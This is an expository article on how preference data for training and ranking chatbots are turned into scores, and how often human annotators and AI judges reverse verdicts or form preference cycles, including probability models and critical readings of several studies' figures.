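# Inconsistency and preference cycles in the data used to train and rank AI models

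## How preference data become scores, and what counts as inconsistency

Preference data record which of two answers somebody liked better. Companies that build chatbots collect large amounts of these data to train chatbots towards the answers people prefer and to rank finished chatbots against one another. Each record is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The label may come from an annotator (a person who labels or rates answers for a dataset) or from an AI judge (a language model that a developer prompts to pick the better answer).

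Both kinds of judge can be inconsistent. A judge may give the opposite verdict when asked the same question again, or may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Training and ranking both turn the verdicts into one score per item, and no set of scores can represent such a cycle, so it matters how often cycles occur.

### From verdicts to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an early and influential method. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. A more common interface shows two answers and a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, that a five-point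 scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work forces a choice. Other datasets start with a separate rating for each answer and then pair the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Whatever the scale, according to Lambert in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

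Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with one answer and outputs a single score. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, then

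P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

The log-odds that A beats B equal a − b, the difference between their scores. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A is one point ahead of B, so the odds are exp(1), about 2.7 to 1, and A wins 73% of the time. B is also one point ahead of C, so it wins equally often. A is two points ahead of C, so the odds are exp(2), about 7.4 to 1, and A wins 88% of the time. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

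Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a reward model, each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's label. If two answers score one point apart, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when they chose the lower-scoring one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

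A leaderboard applies the same formula to whole chatbots. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site, now called Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for one or declare a tie. A plain win rate would overrate a chatbot that faced weak opponents. The site first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and later switched to a rescaled Bradley-Terry score, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) writes the Bradley-Terry model with one coefficient per chatbot and notes that ordinary logistic regression finds the best-fitting values.

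Chatbot rankings have far more evidence behind each score than reward models do. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites an Arena dataset of 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 matches per chatbot. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer is compared only once, with one other answer. N answers therefore get N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. Because an answer's single comparison provides almost no information about its score, the reward model has to infer the score from the answer's text, using annotators' choices in other comparisons.

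### Four things under one name

The simplest form of inconsistency is a reversal, in which one judge compares the same two answers twice and gives opposite verdicts. The flip rate is the share of repeated comparisons that result in a reversal. If ties are excluded, test-retest agreement is one minus the flip rate. When people rate answers individually, the equivalent of a reversal is a large gap between one person's two ratings of the same answer.

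A looser form of inconsistency is scoring nearly identical items very differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method above), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report an annotator who rated a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls at 100 out of 100 for harm, but gave 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. This is weaker evidence than a reversal, because someone must judge that the two items are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues found candidate pairs with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and an annotator may have had a reason to treat two such requests differently.

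A cyclic triple occurs when one judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can appear even if the judge compares each pair only once, whereas a reversal is a change of verdict when the same pair is judged again. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI judges that set priorities for housing and emergency care, illustrates the difference with two imaginary judges. The first answers according to a new random order on each run, so it never produces a cycle within a run, but half its verdicts flip from one run to the next. The second gives the same cyclic verdicts on every run, so it never reverses any.

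Finally, a group can have a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, even when each member's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks X over Y over Z, another Y over Z over X, and a third Z over X over Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, uses this case to warn against inferring individual intransitivity from pooled choices, and also describes the reverse case. If one person cycles in one direction, another cycles in the opposite direction, and a third ranks X over Y over Z, the pooled majorities rank X over Y over Z, although two of the three people have cyclic preferences.

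Reversals, uneven treatment of similar items and cyclic triples are contradictions within a single judge, whereas ordinary disagreement is between people. Two annotators can disagree on every pair even if each would give the same answers again next month. They may interpret "helpful" differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes it to mean "informative" and another "emotionally supportive". Repeating the questions would not reveal that difference, because each annotator would keep using their own interpretation.

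The Bradley-Terry formula does not distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within one annotator. Sun and colleagues derive it for preference labels by assuming that every annotator is deterministic, with a personal bias towards or against each answer, so all the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. They note that one can also derive it from fixed scores and random outcomes. A 73% chance that A beats B could therefore mean that 73% of people always choose A, or that a single person chooses A 73% of the time.

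### What chance alone produces

Comparing three items in pairs takes three verdicts, each with two possible outcomes, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them match the six ways to rank three items, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair therefore produces a cycle one time in four, and reverses its verdict half the time when a pair is repeated.

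Real judges do better than a coin. The simplest model of one gives the judge a true order and a probability e of getting any pair wrong, independently each time. Ask about the same pair twice and there are four outcomes:

- right both times, with probability (1−e)²
- wrong both times, with probability e²
- right and then wrong, with probability e(1−e)
- wrong and then right, with probability e(1−e)

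The last two are flips, so the flip rate is 2e(1−e). With e = 0.1 that is 18%.

For cycles, let the true order be A over B over C and ask about each pair once.

| Pairs judged wrongly | Resulting pattern | Probability | At e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | (1−e)³ | 72.9% |
| A–B | B, A, C | e(1−e)² | 8.1% |
| B–C | A, C, B | e(1−e)² | 8.1% |
| A–C | cycle | e(1−e)² | 8.1% |
| A–B and B–C | cycle | e²(1−e) | 0.9% |
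| A–B and A–C | B, C, A | e²(1−e) | 0.9% |
| B–C and A–C | C, A, B | e²(1−e) | 0.9% |
| all three | C, B, A | e³ | 0.1% |

The two cyclic rows add up to e(1−e)² + e²(1−e), which simplifies to e(1−e). The cycle rate is therefore exactly half the flip rate, or 9% here. About 27% of the triples contain at least one mistake, but two thirds of those still form a consistent order, so the cycle rate can be low even when there are many errors.

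The flip formula also covers two people who share the same true preference and err independently: they disagree with probability 2e(1−e). The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An error rate of about 16% would produce that figure if their tastes were identical, but large enough differences in taste could also produce it without any errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study of the same training method, reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably due to oversights, though people also give way to one another in discussion.

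Older work often reports cycles using Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency (1940), which is one minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. That maximum is half of all triples for five items and falls towards a quarter as the number of items grows. A quarter is also the average share of cyclic triples when choices are random. For a large set of items the coefficient is therefore close to 1 − 4r, where r is the cycle rate, so a cycle rate of 9% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.64. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on a map, computes the coefficient separately for each participant, using software that also gives the number of cycles expected from random choice. Ties change the maximum. Without ties, at most two of the four triples among four items can be inconsistent, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal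 pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four can be when a judge may declare a tie.

### When errors are unequal

The ratio of one half assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that errors are independent. The first assumption is false even for a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, this judge gets A–B and B–C wrong 27% of the time each, but A–C only 12% of the time. A cycle arises when only A–C is wrong, or when A–B and B–C are both wrong and A–C is right. This happens in 12.7% of triples. The average flip rate over the three pairs is 33%, so the ratio is 0.38 instead of 0.5.

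A judge might instead err on 2% of the A–B and B–C comparisons and 20% of the A–C ones, perhaps because A and C have strengths that are hard to weigh against each other. The cycle rate is then 19% and the average flip rate 13%, so cycles are now more common than flips even though the judge still has a consistent underlying order.

A cycle rate of 13% is hard to interpret on its own. The Bradley-Terry model predicts roughly that rate for three answers spaced one point apart, but if a judge flips only 5% of verdicts, independent slips would produce far fewer cycles. The rate also depends on which items are compared. Pokharel and colleagues prove that when evenly spaced items follow the Bradley-Terry model, nearly all cycles come from close neighbours, and the cycle rate falls towards zero as the list gets longer. Counting cycles is also not a very sensitive test. In the simulations of *Testing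 for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), the Kendall-Smith test, still a standard tool, had limited power to detect data that no set of scores fits.

Independence is the weaker assumption for AI judges. A judge that makes the same mistake every time has a flip rate of zero, but any cycles it produces remain when the comparisons are repeated. People can also reverse their verdicts without producing cycles. For example, someone in the mood for short answers this morning will favour them in every comparison, and so may contradict yesterday's verdicts.

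Birnbaum recommends asking every question twice to separate real cycles from errors. His model lets error rates differ from pair to pair and lets people hold different true patterns, including cyclic ones. The table above assumes a single fixed order, which Birnbaum notes elsewhere is a special case. He applied the model to an experiment in which 100 people chose between gambles, in 11 sets of three, on two occasions. In one set, 17 people gave the same cycle both times. A judge with a true order and a 10% error rate would do that about 0.7% of the time. Birnbaum estimated that 38% of the participants truly had a cyclic preference in that set, with a lower bound of 24%, and that the average over all 11 sets was about 18%. The gambles were designed to provoke cycles, so these figures do not carry over to chatbot answers. They do show that some human cycles are more than noise, and that questions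 must be repeated to identify which ones.

### Why most datasets cannot reveal inconsistency

Most datasets for training reward models have one pair of answers per prompt, with one label. Researchers can't tell whether an annotator would reverse a judgment without a second label from the same person, and a preference cycle requires at least three answers. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because the same annotators had rated similar prompts in them. They write that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed for such a check.

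Datasets with more answers per prompt often rule out cycles by construction. An InstructGPT labeler who ranked nine answers contributed 36 pairs, and all 36 are consistent because they come from one list. Pairs that a developer derives from numerical ratings can't form a cycle either. The labeler may have been quite unsure of the order, but the resulting pairs don't show it.

To detect a cyclic triple, one judge has to compare all three pairs separately, so the data must include at least three answers to a prompt and some way to identify which judge gave each label. If a judge sees a random 40% of the possible pairs, all three pairs in a given triple are present only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). Detecting a majority cycle requires several judges for every pair. Leaderboard votes come closest to meeting this requirement, but they come from many visitors using their own prompts, so a cycle among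 chatbots there describes the crowd's combined preferences, not any one voter's.

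## Repeated items: how often people contradict their own ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where an annotator had scored the same or nearly the same item more than once. In PRISM, people talked with chatbots and scored their answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Because both datasets contain ratings rather than choices between two answers, the study measures the gaps between an annotator's scores, not how often a choice flipped.

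The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. Two prompts counted as a match at 0.90 or above in PRISM and at 0.70 or above in PluriHarms, where no annotator saw the same prompt twice. A matched pair counted as inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

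| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean gap between the two scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

### Why the PRISM rates disagree

The two PRISM rates, 19.9% and 56.4%, differ by a factor of almost three, but in principle both could be right. A pooled rate gives more weight to people with many pairs. If a few consistent annotators supplied most of the 683 pairs, the pooled rate could be low even if the typical annotator was inconsistent.

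The mean gap of 23.7 points makes that unlikely. About 80% of the 683 pairs have gaps below 15 points. Even if all those gaps were 14 points, the inconsistent pairs would have to average 63 to produce that mean. The 44 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined most closely averaged 35.

An appendix to the paper suggests a simpler explanation. It lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.90 threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. If the large gaps in that pool averaged 37 points and the small ones 7, the overall mean would be 23.5. The 56.4% and the 23.7 therefore probably come from this pool, and the 19.9% from the pool of 683. The paper describes both pools as pairs from one annotator above the threshold and doesn't explain how 43,933 pairs were reduced to 683.

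In the larger pool, the researchers matched items by prompt, so a pair could contain two different answers to the same prompt. An annotator who gives a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 is rating them properly. Even in the smaller pool, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the larger pool, the inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.60 or 1.00. Loosely similar prompts give people more reason to score differently, so the rate should fall as the matches get closer. Ghafouri and colleagues present the flat rate as a sign of robustness, but it suggests that most of the gaps reflect differences between the answers. The 56.4% figure therefore doesn't show that the typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

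### Identical items with different scores

The clearest contradictions are the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores form three pairs, all more than 15 points apart, so this annotator may account for three of the 44.

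The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so, as the paper acknowledges, they can't be used to estimate how often people score identical pairs inconsistently. The 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM's smaller pool would mean that the scores were close to random if the pool contained 50 fully identical pairs, but would be 9% of them if it contained 500.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 into four classes. Two of the terms come from older research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The term goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

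| Class | Cases | Mean gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

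The classification depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes. They cite the close link between content and class as support for the classes, but that link follows largely from their reasoning. Someone whose hand slipped on the rating scale would produce the same scores as someone without an opinion.

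The filter also did not account for what came earlier in the conversation. One annotator scored the same polite reply to a thank-you at 100 and at 50. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so the annotator may have given the lower score because the conversation was worse.

### The same request in different words

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. In each of the other four, one prompt was worse than the other, so a sensible annotator would score it higher. For example, one prompt asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat.

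Many annotators rated these four pairs differently in the way the researcher expected, and the headline rate counts them as inconsistent. According to the percentages in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 large gaps were on these pairs and in the expected direction. Another 31 were in the opposite direction, and 82 were on the equivalent pairs. The remaining 21 are presumably gaps of exactly 15 points, which the 240 includes but the appendix's classes don't. The main text defines the classes differently, in a way that can't produce a total of 240. Without the expected differences, the PluriHarms rate falls from 36% to between 17% and 20%.

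The three equivalent pairs are the better test:

| Request | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | Annotators with a gap above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's boron controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the security request, the two averages are almost the same, but more than a fifth of annotators changed their ratings by over 30 points in one direction or the other, so individual annotators seem to have been inconsistent. On the reactor request, annotators rated the first wording 15 points more harmful on average, so many of them must have reacted to the wording in the same way. The first version mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximizing power output, and some annotators may have seen a real difference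 between the two. Almost everyone rated the Goldman Sachs question near zero, where ratings have little room to move.

A follow-up survey of 15 people adds little evidence. Two of them (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on at least one of two reworded requests. The paper also reports an average shift of 17.7 points for the two requests, which is hard to reconcile with the other 13 participants having shifted by less than 15 points on both.

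### Do steadier annotators give harsher ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their measure of inconsistency uses ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings varied as much within a theme as across prompts picked at random. Because the prompts within a theme differ, an annotator can also get a high ratio by carefully separating mild requests from severe ones.

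Annotators with ratios below the median gave ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency lowers harm ratings rather than adding symmetric noise. Their abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but 13.2 is the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

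People who use the top of the scale for nearly everything dangerous could produce the same pattern. For example, two annotators who would repeat all their ratings exactly might each rate five dangerous prompts on one theme and five harmless prompts on others. Both give the harmless prompts 0. The first gives every dangerous prompt 100, resulting in a mean of 50 and a ratio of zero. The second rates the dangerous prompts 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, resulting in a mean of 35 and a ratio of about 0.17. The second annotator looks more lenient and less consistent because they made finer distinctions. Dividing by each person's own baseline doesn't remove this effect. The published figures don't show how much of the correlation arises this way, but repeated prompts would.

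The ratio also varies more by topic than by annotator. In the researchers' statistical model, harm themes account for about half of the variance in the ratio, and differences between annotators account for about a tenth. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, which makes it hard to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

The 18.6% is also hard to trace. To simulate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating passed 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts used to calculate the percentage. If the 18.6% counts all 28 changes, there were about 150 prompts, and removing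 the less consistent half changed the verdict on only about 11% of them. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also change some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested people's choices between two answers. It examined whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They answered on a five-point scale that separated strong from slight preferences and included "about the same". Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

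They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been slight.

If every choice has the same error rate e, the flip rate is 2e(1−e), so a flip rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%. The same calculation, done separately, gives 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. Assuming equal error rates gives the lowest average error rate consistent with a given flip rate. If people chose at random on 64% of the pairs and made no mistakes on the rest, the flip rate would still be 32%, but the average error rate would be 32% instead of 20%.

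However, the true flip rate may be below 32% because of ties. The study counts a change from "A slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to agree, even though the rater hasn't reversed their preference, and it gives no separate figure for such changes.

The sample is also small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because only ten people made all the judgments. If the strength of a preference made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 73.9% and 58.6% would still occur about one time in six. The pairs were also not typical, because a language model had chosen, for each participant, the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the personal details changed the answer most.

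Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers kept only 291 strong ones for their reward model. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly, which the paper describes as close to the retest agreement of 73.9%. But a model's accuracy can exceed retest agreement, because an error in either of a person's two choices can make them disagree, while a model that always predicted the true preference would miss only when the single recorded choice was wrong. If 15% of recorded choices were wrong, that model would be right 85% of the time.

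People can be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, annotators rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every second rating was within one point of the first, while two ratings picked at random would be that close about half the time. On a preference scale, however, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

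### Showing items twice to check annotators

A company can also find careless annotators by giving each annotator some items twice and counting how often the two labels match. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this self-consistency monitoring in *How Humans Help LLMs*.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label a sample of the same items, but the expert has tastes too. If 70% of people would choose answer A, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree on that pair only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for an annotator who tosses a coin. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an ideal test would need to tell careful annotators from careless ones, assuming the tester knew how people in general would choose on every pair. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the test needed between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to reduce errors to a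 reasonable level.

In their model of repeats, an annotator treats each item carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. A careful annotator can still waver, and gives two different labels with probability δ/2. The chance that the labels match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

An annotator who is careful on 80% of items and never wavers on those will match 90% of the time. Care and wavering enter the formula only through the product η(1 − δ), which is 0.36 for the 68% match rate in the three-day retest. That rate could come from participants who paid attention to 36% of the pairs and never wavered on those, or from participants who considered every pair carefully and changed their minds on 32% of them. The company therefore needs a separate estimate of δ to judge an annotator's effort from the match rate. Liu and colleagues argue that δ should be small for a committed annotator,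 and compare the two methods over a range of assumed values.

Repeats can be more informative even when δ is large. In the expert example, a fully careful annotator matches the expert 8 percentage points more often than one who answers at random. With repeats, the difference would be 18 points, even if honest wavering explained all of the disagreement in the three-day retest.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. But twenty repeats allow only a rough check. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will match on 14 or more of them about 6% of the time, and someone with a true match rate of 70% will match on fewer than 14 about 39% of the time. A high match rate also doesn't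 prove that the labels are good, since an annotator who always picks the longer answer will match every time.

### When someone swaps the recorded choice

Annotators may also fail to notice when their recorded choice is wrong. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and first demonstrated it by asking people to choose between photographs of faces and then handing them the one they had rejected. Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to preference data in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot answers and wrote a justification for each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

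Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants never chose a second time, so the 91% of swaps that went undetected is not a flip rate. The page showed only one answer, and participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some participants noticed more than they reported during the task. Nine who had not objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some of the written justifications fitted the original choice better than the swapped one.

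Wu argues that silent doubts make no difference to training, because annotation platforms store only the label. But ordinary platforms store the label the annotator chose, without swapping it afterwards. The experiment is more relevant to quality checks that ask annotators to explain or confirm their choices. Many of Wu's participants gave fluent reasons for a choice they hadn't made, so a good explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference.

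### Whether an unstable answer is a preference

On the standard view, choice is partly random, and people change their answers when their preference is weak. An annotator who picks A over B 75% of the time prefers A somewhat, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a score 1.1 points higher for A than for B. The model predicts that this annotator, asked twice, will make the same choice 62.5% of the time, so a result like the 58.6% agreement for slight preferences doesn't contradict it. Any single label is unreliable, but the share of labels favoring A approaches 75% as more are collected.

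Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-choice view for many constructed preferences, but they argue that it does not separate weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that depend on features a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or the order of presentation. Richer statistical models could give each annotator or item its own noise level. They think this would still blur the difference between an answer without information and one that is informative only under a particular wording, even though the two need different remedies.

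For pairwise labels, non-attitudes seem the less serious problem. If annotators have no preference and choose at random, their labels split evenly, and a model with enough data correctly gives both answers the same score. But the company has paid for labels that contain no information, and needs additional labels that reflect real preferences to compensate.

Wording effects are worse because more data don't remove them. If a phrase makes most annotators harsher, averaging over a thousand annotators leaves the same shift as averaging over ten. The evidence for such a shared effect in PluriHarms is weak, though. The average rating moved by 15 points on the reactor request, but by only about one point on the security request and not at all on the Goldman Sachs question. Ghafouri and colleagues also rely on the link between inconsistency and lenient harm ratings, but that link may partly reflect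 how people use the top of the scale.

A more mundane explanation is inattention, which clearer instructions and better screening would reduce. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. They also say it is still unclear how common the problem is in other datasets and how it affects finished models.

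Researchers would need at least four judgments of each pair to tell whether people are slightly unsure about everything or have no preference on some pairs and a firm one on the rest. The three-day retest could be explained by a 20% error rate on every pair or by random choices on 64% of pairs. With three judgments per pair, both explanations predict three identical verdicts on 52% of pairs. With four, verdicts should split evenly on about 15% of pairs under the uniform error rate and on 24% under random choice. A study would need roughly 150 to 200 pairs to detect that difference.

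## Repeated items: whether AI judges are steadier than people

Collecting four judgments of each pair from the same person is slow, and the person may remember earlier answers. A developer can submit the same pair to an AI judge fifty times, each in a fresh session with nothing carried over from earlier runs.

The verdicts can still vary, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated runs should be nearly identical. At 1, it picks each word with the probability it has calculated for that word.

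### Fifty verdicts on each pair

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, with ties allowed. The temperature was 1, and the order of the answers was random on every run. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so the reversal rates are probably higher than for typical pairs.

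| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with the same verdict in all 50 runs | 8 | 10 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The flip rate here is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict on that question. It is lower than the flip rate in a retest, so a rate of 20% in the table corresponds to a retest rate of at least 32%. Converting the published rates for each question gives an average retest rate of at least 18% for both judges. The rate of 56% comes from a reasoning question on which 44% of the runs gave a tie, the most common verdict, and the rest chose one answer or the other.

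About half of the questions produced roughly 90% of the flips. These questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. The judges rarely flipped on factual questions.

The meaning of these rates is unclear because the paper uses the letter A both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. If A is a particular answer, a flip rate of 0% means that the judge chose the same answer wherever it appeared. If A is a position, 0% means that the judge always chose the same position, and so changed its preferred answer about half the time. The results for individual questions favor the first reading, because both judges chose B in all 50 runs on one question and A in all 50 on several others, which position alone can hardly explain. On that reading, A's wins on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge may show a preference for the model's own answers, which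 Yagubyan suggests as a partial explanation. They don't show a bias towards the first position.

Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to small technical variations in how OpenAI's servers run the model. If the order of the answers was still random, a preference for one position could also have caused them. One question had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, the rate expected from a judge that always picks the same position.

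### Correcting for chance

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available models three times each on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which a judge picks the better of two chatbots or declares a tie. They used 761 comparisons, a temperature of 0.6 and the same prompt each time, so the order of the answers was presumably fixed. Instead of a flip rate, they report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

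α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose a judge chooses A and B equally often across a dataset and changes 10% of its verdicts on a second run. Randomly shuffled verdicts would differ 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.8. If the judge instead chose A 95% of the time, shuffled verdicts would differ only 9.5% of the time. The same 10% flip rate would then give an alpha just below zero, which means the verdicts were no more repeatable than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a version of alpha that gives less weight to a change from a win to a tie than to a change from one winner to the other.

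Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3, all well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly take as good agreement. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of comparisons. Its flip rate, the share of all comparisons on which two runs picked at random would disagree, is therefore between 26% and 39%, counting changes to and from a tie. It would be 26% if only one run differed on each of the remaining 38.7% of comparisons, and 39% if all three differed from each other.

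### The same repeat for people and models

In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had one person and GPT-4o each label the same 339 news articles twice. The articles were in four languages, and each label was one of 17 topics, such as sport or politics. The second time, neither had access to the earlier labels.

The person's alpha was 0.796 and GPT-4o's was 0.934. If all 17 topics were equally common, two randomly shuffled sets of labels would differ on about 94% of articles. On that assumption, the person changed about 19% of the labels and GPT-4o changed about 6%. The difference is large, but one annotator can't represent people in general.

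Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert with three AI models on three Sumerian myths. The expert and the models divided each myth into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Each model did it ten times in fresh sessions, with almost no time between them.

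Shvets measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the functions, kappa was between 0.17 and 0.29 for the human and between 0.50 and 0.85 for the models. The human placed the boundaries between segments much more consistently, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.73. Shvets treats the difference between the human and the models as qualitative only, because the human's runs were months apart and the models' were not.

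Kappa also makes some of the human's changes look larger than they were. In one myth, the human often began the same function one step earlier or later in another run. This happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Every line between the two starting points then counts as a disagreement, even though the human saw much the same sequence of events in both runs.

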